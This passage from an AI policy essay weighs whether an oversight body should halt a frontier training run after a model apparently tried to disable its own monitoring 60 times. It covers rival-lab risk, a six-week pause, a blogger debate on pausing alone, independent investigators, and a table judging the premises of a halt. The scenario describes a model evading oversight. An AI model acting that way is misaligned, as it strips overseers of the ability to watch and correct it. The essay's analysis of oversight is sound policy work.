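In the last row, the half-point of risk from the rival counts five times as much as all the losses from the delay. But q could also be negative. If Lifland and colleagues are right that rivals rely on copying American models, a halt might reduce the risk from abroad. A half-point reduction would make the halt worthwhile even if the American run were perfectly safe. The decision depends heavily on how the rival would respond, which the body cannot learn from testing the American model.

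A short halt partly avoids the problem. After six weeks, the American company would still be about 11 weeks ahead. Investigators could use the time to find out why the model attacked its monitoring, and officials could contact the rival's government. If the rival were Chinese, officials could use the incident hotline that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

If the investigators found no explanation in six weeks, the body would have to decide whether the company should stop even if its rival doesn't, a question on which the bloggers Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's view that a global pause would be best, but that careful developers who stop alone may make things worse if no global pause follows. Mowshowitz answers that anyone helping to build something that might kill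 everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. Alexander's argument is strongest if the American company is clearly safer than its rival, but the body has little reason to assume this when the company's model has just tried to disable its own monitoring 60 times.

The body would also need staff who could check the company's explanation within days. They might repeat part of the training with different instructions to see whether the behaviour disappeared or only became harder to detect. If only the company's engineers could do this work, the body would be relying on people whose employer was losing $5 million a day.

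### A verdict on each premise

| Premise | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Officials can define what they are halting | True enough for large training runs, but doubtful for models that users can modify |
| They can measure its harm | False for catastrophes, though they can set limits on abilities and on behaviour in tests |
| Stopping ends the exposure | Mostly true of a single model if the halt comes before release and its weights are secure |
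| The company has reason to obey | Weak under current American law, but a law could change this by requiring permission to train, use and release frontier models |
| A mistaken halt costs less than a mistaken continuation | Probably true of a halt lasting weeks, but uncertain for a long one while rivals continue |
| Competent outsiders exist | True of a few small teams, which are not yet enough to oversee the industry |
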